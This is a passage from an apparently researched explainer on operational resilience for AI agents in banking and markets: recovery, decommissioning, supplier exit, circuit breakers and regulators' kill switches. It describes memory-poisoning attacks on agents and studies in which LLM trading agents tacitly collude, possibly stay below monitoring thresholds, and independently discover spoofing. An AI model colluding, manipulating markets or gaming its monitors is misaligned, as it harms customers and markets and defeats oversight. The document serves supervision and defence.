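The article sets no time limit and doesn't specify how much of the normal workload the fallback must handle. A bank with two trained officers could claim to have a manual process, even though it would soon fall behind. The business impact analysis should therefore include a staffing calculation like the insurer's, and supervisors should ask to see it. The NFRA also tells its supervisors to press institutions for contingency plans focused on customer services and high-risk uses, and for reviews after security incidents.

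The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) recommends that financial firms extend their continuity plans to cover models whose performance deteriorates, as well as ordinary system failures. A model can keep running while its decisions get worse, and a plan that begins only when the system goes offline would not start in that case. The report also recommends that firms set up fallbacks and test them in regular drills. These recommendations don't bind Indian banks unless the central bank turns them into rules.

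According to DIGIT, the FSB's voluntary practices cover continuity as part of managing outside suppliers. Its June draft also advises firms to consider the cost of contingency planning when they choose a model. For the insurer, a fair comparison would include the pay of any staff it keeps only for the fallback, which would reduce the savings from AI.

The DFSA paper defines trusted recovery as restoring critical operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. It treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the outcomes as part of recovery. By this standard, the invented bank has not recovered if its agents are running again but nobody has found the two missing receipts. The agents would be working from a ledger that is wrong by £70,000.

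The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, similarly requires financial firms recovering from a technology incident to carry out checks, including reconciliations, to protect the integrity of their data.

### Restarting the agents

The bank first has to find the cause, because a restart may only hide the symptoms for a while, particularly if the fault occurs only with certain files. In the lending example, staff can give the repaired credit agent the files with blank debt fields and check that it now refers them to a person. The FSB's June draft recommends a review after each incident and notes that traditional reviews may miss causes specific to AI, such as social biases in training data.

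Next, staff check the agents' memory and data. The FSB describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker inserts malicious data into an agent's knowledge base and influences its behaviour over time. Suppose the document agent reads a forged document on 3 March and records in its memory that a certain accountant's figures need no checking. If the bank notices on 24 March and restores the previous day's backup, it also restores the false note.

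The bank needs a copy of the agent's memory from before 3 March, and then has to add back the later entries that staff have verified. It must also recheck the loans from those three weeks that relied on the accountant's figures. If the bank can't date the contamination, it may be safer to start with an empty memory, though the agent will work less efficiently for a while.

The FSB draft warns that when a version change has reduced performance, recovery and rollback to the earlier version may be difficult or impossible for some AI systems. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the bank has to treat the replacement like any other model update and reopen the approval.

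Once staff have reconciled the records and replaced any credentials an intruder might hold, the bank can restore permissions in stages:

1. The monitoring and the gateway start first, and staff confirm that the stop controls still work.
2. The document, credit and fraud agents read files and draft results, but can't change records.
3. The agents process new applications, and a person checks every decision. The payment agent remains off.
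4. The payment agent releases loans of up to £5,000, each with a person's approval.
5. The bank returns to its normal limits in steps and lets the backlog through gradually.

In the second stage, the bank can take the 180 files that loan officers decided during the manual fallback, run them through the repaired system and compare the results. If the officers' decisions are sound and the agents make no errors on the 180 files, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar files is below 1.7%. It should check files with blank debt fields separately, since there may be only a few of them.

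The executive for lending should authorise each stage, using evidence from people who didn't build the repair. If an agent fails at one stage, the bank returns it to the previous one without repeating the whole shutdown.

### Whether firms rehearse this

The EU act requires financial firms to test their technology continuity and recovery plans at least once a year. In the UK, banks and insurers must set the maximum disruption they can tolerate for each important service and test whether they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Neither rule specifically requires firms to rehearse switching off a group of AI agents and reconciling their unfinished work.

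There is little public evidence that firms run such drills. UK firms keep their self-assessments for the regulator and don't have to publish them, so some may run drills that the public doesn't see. The FSB's account of the insurer reports how much time AI saves, but not how many underwriters could take over the work or whether they have tried. The DFSA paper covers testing of continuity and trusted recovery, but doesn't require firms to run drills.

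The hypothetical bank could run a drill on an ordinary working day, pausing the agents for four hours without warning the loan officers. A small team would stand by to handle urgent payments. The bank would measure how long officers took to open the first file by hand, how many loan applications each officer completed per hour, and how many payments staff failed to match. If the officers together completed eight applications an hour while 30 arrived each hour, the manual fallback could handle about a quarter of normal demand.

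## Retiring agents and replacing a model supplier

Some agents are not worth restarting. Suppose the invented bank samples the repaired credit agent's decisions and finds more than 3% wrong in two consecutive months, which is the bank's condition for withdrawing the model. The bank decides to retire and replace the agent. It has to remove the old agent's credentials, permissions and memory, and deal with the other agents that still send work to the old agent.

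### Decommissioning the credit agent

The bank could retire the agent in this order:

1. It reassigns the agent's duties. From 1 March, the orchestrator sends new applications to the new credit agent, and loan officers finish the old agent's open files. Staff check the old agent's logs as well as its job description, because the leasing department may have been sending it questions without telling anyone.
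2. Staff revoke its credentials and those of its sub-agents. Some systems issue temporary access passes that work until they expire, so an agent with an eight-hour pass could stay active for hours after staff revoke the credential behind it.
3. They withdraw its permissions for tools and data, both in the gateway and in the systems behind it. If the permissions belong to a role called "credit agent" and staff leave them in place, any later agent with that role inherits them.
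4. Developers update everything that calls the old agent or relies on its identity. The gateway, for example, must now accept credit approvals from the new agent and reject them from the old one.
5. The agent's owner closes its inventory entry, noting the date, the reason and the successor. The entry stays in the register, marked "retired".
6. Staff archive or delete its memory.
7. The bank keeps the records of its decisions.

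The fourth step is the hardest in a group of agents. A search of the last 90 days of gateway logs would miss an agent that requests a credit opinion only once a year, when the bank renews overdrafts. The bank should search a full year of logs and have the gateway raise an alarm whenever anything tries to use the old credential, which would reveal both forgotten connections and intruders.

The notes in the agent's memory contain personal data, which UK law doesn't allow the bank to keep for longer than it needs. But if a note influenced a loan, the bank may need it to explain the decision. The bank could copy those notes into an archive that authorised staff can read but agents can't, and delete the rest. The NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* similarly call for rules that cover unstructured data, such as text, from collection to withdrawal. Under the NFRA's rule on logs, the bank must also keep the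 records after it retires the agent, at least until the agent's last loan ends.

The new agent should not automatically inherit the old agent's memory, since that memory may contain the patterns that caused the errors. But the bank should keep the old agent's instructions and settings until the new agent has proved reliable. The old agent can't act without a working credential, but staff can restore it if the new one performs worse.

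### The gap that DCITS found in the FSB's draft

The FSB's June draft explained how to bring an agent into service, with identifiers, certification, boundaries and checkpoints. DCITS replied that the draft did not cover retiring one in the same way. The draft's life cycle included a retirement stage, but DCITS found no instructions there or among the agent controls for handling credentials, permissions, inventory entries or memory. It warned that attackers could still poison an old memory or document store, and asked the FSB to add decommissioning to the tenth practice, on human oversight.

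DCITS has a commercial interest in such controls, but a forgotten key is a real danger. DCITS's list is incomplete for agents that work together because it leaves out reassigning duties and updating the other agents.

The published summaries don't show whether the final report closed the gap. The FSB's additions on agents and documentation could cover retirement, but neither DIGIT's summary of the 12 practices nor The Express Tribune's account of the changes on agents mentions decommissioning.

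The FSB dropped the "synthetic employees" advice, which DCITS had used to argue that onboarding implies offboarding. Agents need offboarding even without the comparison to employees, because a scheduled program might restart one that wasn't properly retired.

### What the rules require when a firm leaves a supplier

The new credit agent may run on the same supplier's model as the old one. Replacing the supplier as well is a larger task.

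Under the FSB's twelfth practice, firms should manage the risks of using outside AI suppliers, including dependence on a few companies and disruption to the firm's business. According to the draft, a supplier can be easier to replace if the firm can access data and move it elsewhere (portability).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further and is binding. It requires firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support their critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service to its customers. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. The contract must provide for a transition period during which the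 old supplier continues the service. The invented bank is British, so the act would apply to a subsidiary in the EU but not to the bank itself.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises UK banks and insurers, expects firms to plan for two kinds of exit when they outsource something material. Its 2021 supervisory statement describes a planned exit as one made for commercial, performance or strategic reasons, and a stressed exit as one that follows an event such as the supplier's failure or insolvency. The PRA does not prescribe a method for a stressed exit and is mainly concerned with whether important services continue.

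A bank can test a replacement model more thoroughly in a planned exit than in a sudden one. In a planned exit over nine months, it can run the old and new models side by side on the same applications. If the supplier becomes insolvent, the old model may be gone the next day, and the bank can compare the new model's answers only with those it has already saved from the old one.

The *Guiding Opinions* from China's NFRA tell institutions to avoid relying too heavily on individual technology services and to manage their supply of computing power, models, data and tools. They also encourage large institutions to supply computing services to smaller ones. That would help a small bank that can't afford its own equipment, but would also give it another supplier to plan for.

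### What the bank must be able to move

An exit plan is of little use if the bank's instructions and test results exist only on the supplier's platform. The bank should keep its own copy of the following:

| What to keep | In what form | What may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Plain text with all earlier versions | Wording that suits the old model's habits |
| Rules | Code or written rules outside the supplier's platform | Settings made in the supplier's own menus |
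| Test sets | Loan files, correct answers and the old model's answers | The old test scores, which say little about the new model |
| Logs | Complete messages and tool calls in an open format | The ability to rerun the old model |
| Agent memory | The original text | A search index built with the old supplier's model |
| Adaptations of the model | The examples used to train it | The adapted model, which often stays with the supplier |

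DCITS recommends storing an agent's instructions, decision rules and workflows as readable documents, separate from any model or platform. Compliance staff can read and challenge these documents, which they can't do with the numbers inside a model. DCITS says its clients' compliance staff review and approve each version, and that agents in different departments share a library of several hundred such documents. It also wants the FSB to extend its advice on portability to these documents.

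This makes the text easier to move, but the new model may follow it differently. Given the prompt "refer unusual cases to a loan officer", one model could refer 5% of applications and another 25%. At 240 applications a day, referrals would rise from 12 to 60, exceeding the 40 that two loan officers can review at 20 each.

### Testing the new model with the other agents

Suppose the bank has fixed the earlier fault by having the credit agent refer every blank debt field to a person. The bank then moves only the document agent to a new supplier. The new model writes "none found" where the old one left a blank. Because the field is no longer blank, the credit agent doesn't refer it to a person and treats "none found" as zero debt. The earlier fault has returned, even though each agent follows its instructions.

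The bank therefore needs to rerun its tests of the whole lending process. If it replaces the models of the four lending agents one at a time, it should rerun these tests after each replacement, four times in all. Replacing all four together requires only one round of tests, but makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

A new agent with a lower average error rate can also make mistakes that the old one didn't. Suppose the old credit agent gets 50 of 1,000 test files wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, including 15 that the old one also got wrong. The new agent corrects 35 of the old mistakes but makes 25 new ones. The bank should look at those 25 files before it switches, because they may all come from one type of business.

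Switching suppliers can also weaken checking if the bank's checking agent already uses the second supplier's model. If the first supplier fails and the bank moves its credit agent to that model, lending continues, but the checker is likely to miss more of the credit agent's mistakes because both agents now share a model. The bank could have loan officers check more files until it finds another model for the checker.

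DCITS describes repeated tests of this kind at a private bank, where an agent plays the client so that relationship managers can practise handling objections. Two other roles score and review the conversations. The tests use scripted dialogues covering 13 types of client situation, and the bank requires every violation of its most serious conduct rules to be caught. It repeats the tests whenever it changes the version of the agent or its skills. DCITS doesn't publish detailed results, so the case shows that a bank can organise such tests, but not how many faults they find.

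### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

A bank can lose access to a model even if its supplier is solvent and wants to keep providing it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

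The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the government revoked public access to Fable 5 because of security fears. On either account, a British bank would have lost access to the model.

The withdrawal was a mild test for financial firms because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A bank that tests and approves models carefully could hardly have started using it on real loans within three days, so the withdrawal more likely interrupted trials and software development than lending. Firms could also go back to an older Anthropic model.

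The same order would do far more damage if it applied to a model that a bank had used for a year. The period between 12 June and 1 July had 12 full working days. In the drill described earlier, 30 applications arrived each hour and staff completed eight by hand, so the queue would grow by 22 an hour, or 2,112 over 12 eight-hour days. If the agents could then process 40 an hour while 30 new ones arrived, the backlog would take about another 26 working days to clear.

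A contract would offer little protection under a government ban, because the transition period that the EU act requires assumes that the old supplier can still legally provide the service.

A second American supplier might have helped, but it would have been subject to the same government. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This delayed a new product but left existing models available, so a bank could still have switched to an earlier OpenAI model.

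Banks also have trouble predicting such measures. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, called the measures an overreaction and the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". In early August, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most advanced models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

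This uncertainty affects ordinary retirements too. Suppose a bank's supplier plans to switch off an old model on 30 September and replace it with a new one that month. If the government holds back the new model, the bank could be left with neither. The bank should negotiate to keep the old model until it has tested and approved the new one.

### Whether a second supplier is worth the cost

Keeping a second supplier ready means paying for another contract, more tests and the staff to run them. Suppose a withdrawal lasts 12 working days and each day without agents costs the bank £125,000 in lost income, overtime and compensation. A backup is worthwhile if:

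yearly chance of a withdrawal > yearly cost of the backup / saving per withdrawal

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Days without agents | Saving per withdrawal | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second supplier | £0 | 12 | £0 | – |
| Signed contract, tests twice a year | £60,000 | 6 | £750,000 | 8% a year |
| Second set of agents ready to run | £250,000 | 2 | £1.25 million | 20% a year |

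The cheaper backup pays for itself if the bank expects a withdrawal more often than about once in 12 years. The full backup costs £190,000 a year more and saves another £500,000 per withdrawal, so the upgrade is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a withdrawal exceeds 38%. A bank that handles urgent payments might decide differently, because one day without agents could cost it much more. The figures exclude risks that the backup creates, such as a second company holding customer data.

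A backup supplier is less useful if the same event can disrupt both suppliers. Suppose each is unavailable 0.5% of the time for unrelated reasons. Both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If they also run on the same cloud, and that cloud fails 0.1% of the time, the total rises to about nine hours. This is a realistic concern because the firms in the UK survey rely heavily on three cloud providers. Some cloud companies also sell several developers' models through one service, which makes switching between models easier, but a fault in that service can cut the bank off from all of them.

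Two suppliers can also make the same mistakes. In its reply to the FSB, AI Standards Lab argues that concentration is a risk to knowledge as well as to supply, because it can lead to correlated errors. A second supplier may therefore protect the bank against a withdrawal but not against errors that both suppliers make.

The bank could instead keep a downloaded model that it can run on its own computers. No supplier can switch off that copy, but the bank needs suitable equipment and has to maintain the model itself. Downloaded software also carries risks, and the NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* require institutions to register open-source software, assess outside components and guard against poisoned ones. For the most urgent loans, the simple program that accepts only complete files may be a better backup, provided it runs outside the cloud that hosts the agents.

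## Limits and halts that cover many firms at once

Stops, manual fallbacks and exit plans protect the firm that has them, but not necessarily the market it trades in. Agents built on similar models may all sell at once. If their firms then switch them off together, the market loses buyers when sellers need them. The Bank of England has therefore asked whether markets need a halt that covers every firm.

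### Why agents at different firms may trade alike

If 100 traders make unrelated mistakes, some buy too much and others sell too much, so the mistakes largely cancel out. They don't cancel out if all the traders make the same mistake. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike AI traders are. They gave seven language models 64 invented market situations that varied in price trends, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its true value. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the value, so the researchers removed that part of each model's orders and compared the rest. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in their remaining behaviour.

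For *N* agents whose remaining behaviour has variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average is:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

Adding agents shrinks only the second part. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. Ten such agents would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent, and even a thousand agents would not bring it below 0.010. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a stronger case, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

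Ross and colleagues also found that two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, but this test was weak. It compared seven of the eight models they list, which come from four companies with two models each, so only three of the 21 pairs were from the same company. The link with capability is better supported, but it also rests on only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

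Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In a simulated market for one share, the same researchers found that AI traders kept the price closer to the share's true value than traders who bought and sold at random did. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the value. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders varied less in their strategies than people did but formed only muted price bubbles.

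The benefit disappeared when the AI traders were all given the same bad information. In each round, Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, and each market used only one AI model. The experiment therefore shows what coordinated deception could do, but ordinary news sources rarely agree so completely.

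### When several loss limits trigger at once

A loss limit stops an agent from trading after it has lost a set amount. This is sensible for one firm, but it can drain a market of liquidity, which is the ability to trade without moving the price much.

Suppose ten trading firms each stand ready to buy £10 million of a company's shares at prices down to 1% below the current one. Their orders are spread evenly across that range and continue at the same density below it. A pension fund then sells £40 million of shares. Six of the ten firms use similar agents with the same loss limit.

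| Situation | Buy orders within 1% | Shares for sale | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten firms trade | £100 million | £40 million | 0.4% |
| One firm stops | £90 million | £40 million | 0.44% |
| Six firms stop | £40 million | £40 million | 1% |
| Six firms stop and each sells £5 million of its own shares | £40 million | £70 million | 1.75% |

If the other four firms have loss limits that trigger after a 1.5% fall, they stop too, and nobody is left to buy, even though every limit has worked as its firm intended.

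A firm that tests its loss limit alone will not notice the danger of several firms stopping trading at once. Suppose each of six firms reaches its limit on 1% of trading days. All six would stop on the same day about once in a trillion days if their losses were independent, but one day in 100 if their agents always lost money together.

During the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, many firms' automated systems paused as prices fell sharply, according to a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

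Firms could reduce the danger by cutting their agents' order sizes in steps. If the six firms in the example halved their buy orders, £70 million of orders would remain, and the pension fund's sale would lower the price by about 0.57%.

### How exchange circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading on an exchange after a large price movement. It stops buyers and sellers at the same time, so no firm has to trade in a market that the others have left.

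American exchanges use two kinds of circuit breaker, one for individual shares and one for the whole market. For most large companies' shares, they reject trades priced more than 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes. If a share stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. The market-wide breaker depends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A 7% fall from the previous day's close stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two levels apply only until 3:25 p.m. European exchanges, including London's, mostly pause individual shares.

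During a pause, firms can check their agents, correct faulty orders and raise cash to cover losses. The exchange then usually reopens with an auction, in which it collects orders and sets the price at which the most shares can trade. This lets buyers who had withdrawn return at the same time.

Very short pauses may help. During the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major share-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. The market-wide circuit breaker stopped American share trading four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the breaker had worked as intended, but the group's members had helped design and run it, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts.

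### The rush to trade before a halt

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that such early selling could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Researchers call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), where volatility rises steeply as the price approaches the threshold for a halt. In their model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It does more good when much of the trading is irrational speculation, and more harm when investors need to trade to share risks.

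In January 2016, China began using a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when a major share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the breaker after four days of use. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the end of restrictions on large shareholders' sales, so the rush to sell before the market closed cannot explain the whole fall.

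The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American thresholds. The narrow gap left little room for prices in China to settle after the first pause.

AI agents might strengthen the magnet effect because each can continuously calculate how far the price is from the threshold. If a hundred agents all sell when the price is one percentage point from the threshold, the halt only makes the crash happen sooner. The studies above do not show whether agents would behave this way, but researchers could test it in a simulation.

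### What Sarah Breeden asked in June 2026

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of a market-wide stop for AI trading. In her speech *Agents of change*, given at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, she said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also said that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets were under stress.

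Breeden listed three possible safeguards for researchers to examine:

- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough
- whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims
- whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* gave kill switches the most prominence, but Breeden raised the idea as a research question. She did not say who would operate a switch, what would trigger it or which markets it would cover.

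Giving agents public policy aims would be difficult. If only one firm penalised its agent for selling into a falling market, for example, that firm would sell later than its competitors and lose more. Such a penalty would probably need a rule that applied to all firms.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would also differ from a circuit breaker because other investors could keep trading. In the example above, ordering the six AI firms to stop would remove £60 million of buy orders while the pension fund continued to sell, so the price would fall by 1% instead of 0.4%. To avoid this, an authority could pause the whole market, or forbid the agents to sell at ever lower prices while letting them keep their buy orders in place.

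The research had already begun when Breeden spoke. *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones that run on language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The BIS announced the project on 4 June and has posted no results on the project's page.

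Officials' warnings have become stronger since then:

- In August, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*.
- On 30 September, Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported the governor's call for such a switch. The term can also refer to a control within a single firm.
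- In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee named collusion between trading agents as one of the risks, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

A year earlier, Hall had told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

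### Collusion without an agreement

A halt does little against collusion, in which firms quietly stop competing, because prices may not move suddenly. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitoring and fines could prevent collusion.

They used a standard economic model named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Two firms sell the same two products, and in each round an AI agent for each firm decides how much of each product to make. The agents can't talk to each other, but both see past quantities, prices and profits. The more the firms make, the lower the price. In the earlier experiment that this one builds on, the price was:

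price = 100 − total quantity / 2

Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. If both compete fully, each product sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the products so that each has a monopoly on one, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, agents simply tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, an ordinary program checked the public results for suspicious patterns, such as firms changing their quantities together or each specialising in one product. The program could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, or suspend it from the market. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

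The idea is to make collusion unprofitable. If *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* the expected size of the penalty, then it is enough that:

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from collusion

With an extra profit of 356 per round and a 50% chance of a penalty, the penalty would have to cost at least 712.

Each set of rules had 90 runs, with three older models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) playing either against themselves or against one another:

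| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the ban was in place. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so using several suppliers would not have prevented the collusion.

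The monitoring program had to intervene often to achieve its result. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It also measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market became, which is much the same as what the researchers measured to grade the runs. The agents may therefore have learned partly to stay below the program's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could exploit fixed thresholds.

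"Severe collusion" here does not necessarily mean higher prices. In the earlier experiment, the agents often settled on dividing the market, with one firm producing about 80 units and the other 5. At that total output, the formula gives a price of 57.5, which is below the competitive price, so the firms were producing too much to profit from the division.

The experiment had only two firms, and they sold goods rather than shares. A financial regulator would also have to consider that agents may move together because they have read the same news. A program that treats every simultaneous move as collusion could fine firms for honest reactions, so investigators would need to test whether the agents still moved together when they received different information.

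### Supervision in four layers

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a system that would detect patterns no single firm can see. It has four layers:

1. Controls next to each model check its behaviour and can slow it down or isolate it within milliseconds.
2. Each firm combines the reports from its own models with information such as its trading limits, and can stop several models together.
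3. Regulators run agents that receive anonymised data from many firms and look for collusion or dangerous concentrations. They can also send firms compulsory changes to their controls.
4. Independent auditors check the other layers.

Spoofing is one example, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. Earlier simulations showed that AI traders could discover spoofing on their own while trying to make a profit. One agent might place misleading buy orders at one firm while another sells at a second firm. Neither firm would see the whole pattern, but the regulator's agents might, and they would then alert a human investigator.

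Kurshan and colleagues say the case study shows how the layers isolate harmful behaviour in real time, but they only describe where each control would go and did not build or test the combined system.

Anonymous data would also be hard to act on in an emergency, because a regulator might learn that three firms were causing a crash without knowing which three to stop. The system would need a secure way to reveal the firms' names once the evidence passed an agreed threshold.

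If a regulator required every firm to use the same loss limit, it could cause the simultaneous exit it wanted to prevent. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied and independent controls, partly so that one attack can't disable them all. Variety would also make a simultaneous exit less likely if the regulator set a common aim and let firms choose different limits.

### Who could order a halt, and on what data

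Several authorities can already stop some trading, but none can stop every AI agent in every market:

| Who | What they can stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange | Trading on its own market, automatically if necessary | It does not see all of a firm's trades elsewhere |
| The FCA | Trading in a particular instrument on British markets, or activities of a firm it authorises | It receives many transaction reports only on the next working day |
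| The SEC in the US | A single security for up to ten business days, or a whole exchange for up to 90 days if the president doesn't object | Its powers don't cover foreign markets |
| The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | No trading directly, but it can recommend action to the FCA and the PRA | They can decline if they explain why |

An exchange is best placed to act within seconds because it sees orders as they arrive. But its data does not show which AI model produced an order. EU rules require firms to identify the algorithm behind each order, but this does not solve the problem, because algorithms at dozens of firms may run on the same model.

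Some of the most important markets have no central exchange. Banks trade most currencies directly with one another or through separate platforms. In October 2016, sterling fell about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading. The Chicago exchange paused its sterling futures, but trading in the currency itself continued. A 2017 report by a BIS committee found that the pause may have added to the problem, because some firms that relied on futures prices to set their own quotes withdrew. A halt in only one country or one kind of market can therefore remove liquidity elsewhere.

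Halts are even harder to apply to bank deposits. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee examined how autonomous systems could make deposits move faster. If 100,000 customers each had £20,000 at one bank and their agents all moved it to a rival, £2 billion could leave within minutes. An authority that halted those transfers would deny people access to their own money, which is far more serious than pausing trading in a share for five minutes.

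### Whether authorities need new powers

People who think existing powers are enough can point out that a circuit breaker responds to a price fall whatever its cause. European trading firms must already be able to cancel their algorithms' orders, and few British firms let agents execute trades. A new AI halt would also create another threshold, and traders might rush to trade before it is reached.

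The case for new powers is that existing ones leave gaps between markets. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that recent European laws offer partial legal foundations, but that none was designed for finance run by agents. Breeden also said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated ones might be needed. If an authority finds a dangerous fault in a widely used model, it cannot issue a single order to stop the model from operating in shares, currencies and payments across several countries.

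Existing powers are probably adequate for a sudden fall in a listed share. Beyond that, authorities most urgently need to know which agents are likely to act together, because otherwise they can't tell when to use a new power. Ross and colleagues suggest that regulators audit how similarly whole populations of models behave, and consider requiring firms to disclose where their models come from. A register of models would help, but it wouldn't show when different models trade alike.

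A regulator could test whether many firms' agents would react the same way by sending 20 firms the same 100 invented market situations, such as a false report that a large bank has failed, and comparing the orders their agents would place. If 17 of the 20 firms' agents sold at once, the regulator could ask the firms to vary their limits before a real crisis. Covering a global market would require foreign regulators to run the same test on their own firms and share the results.
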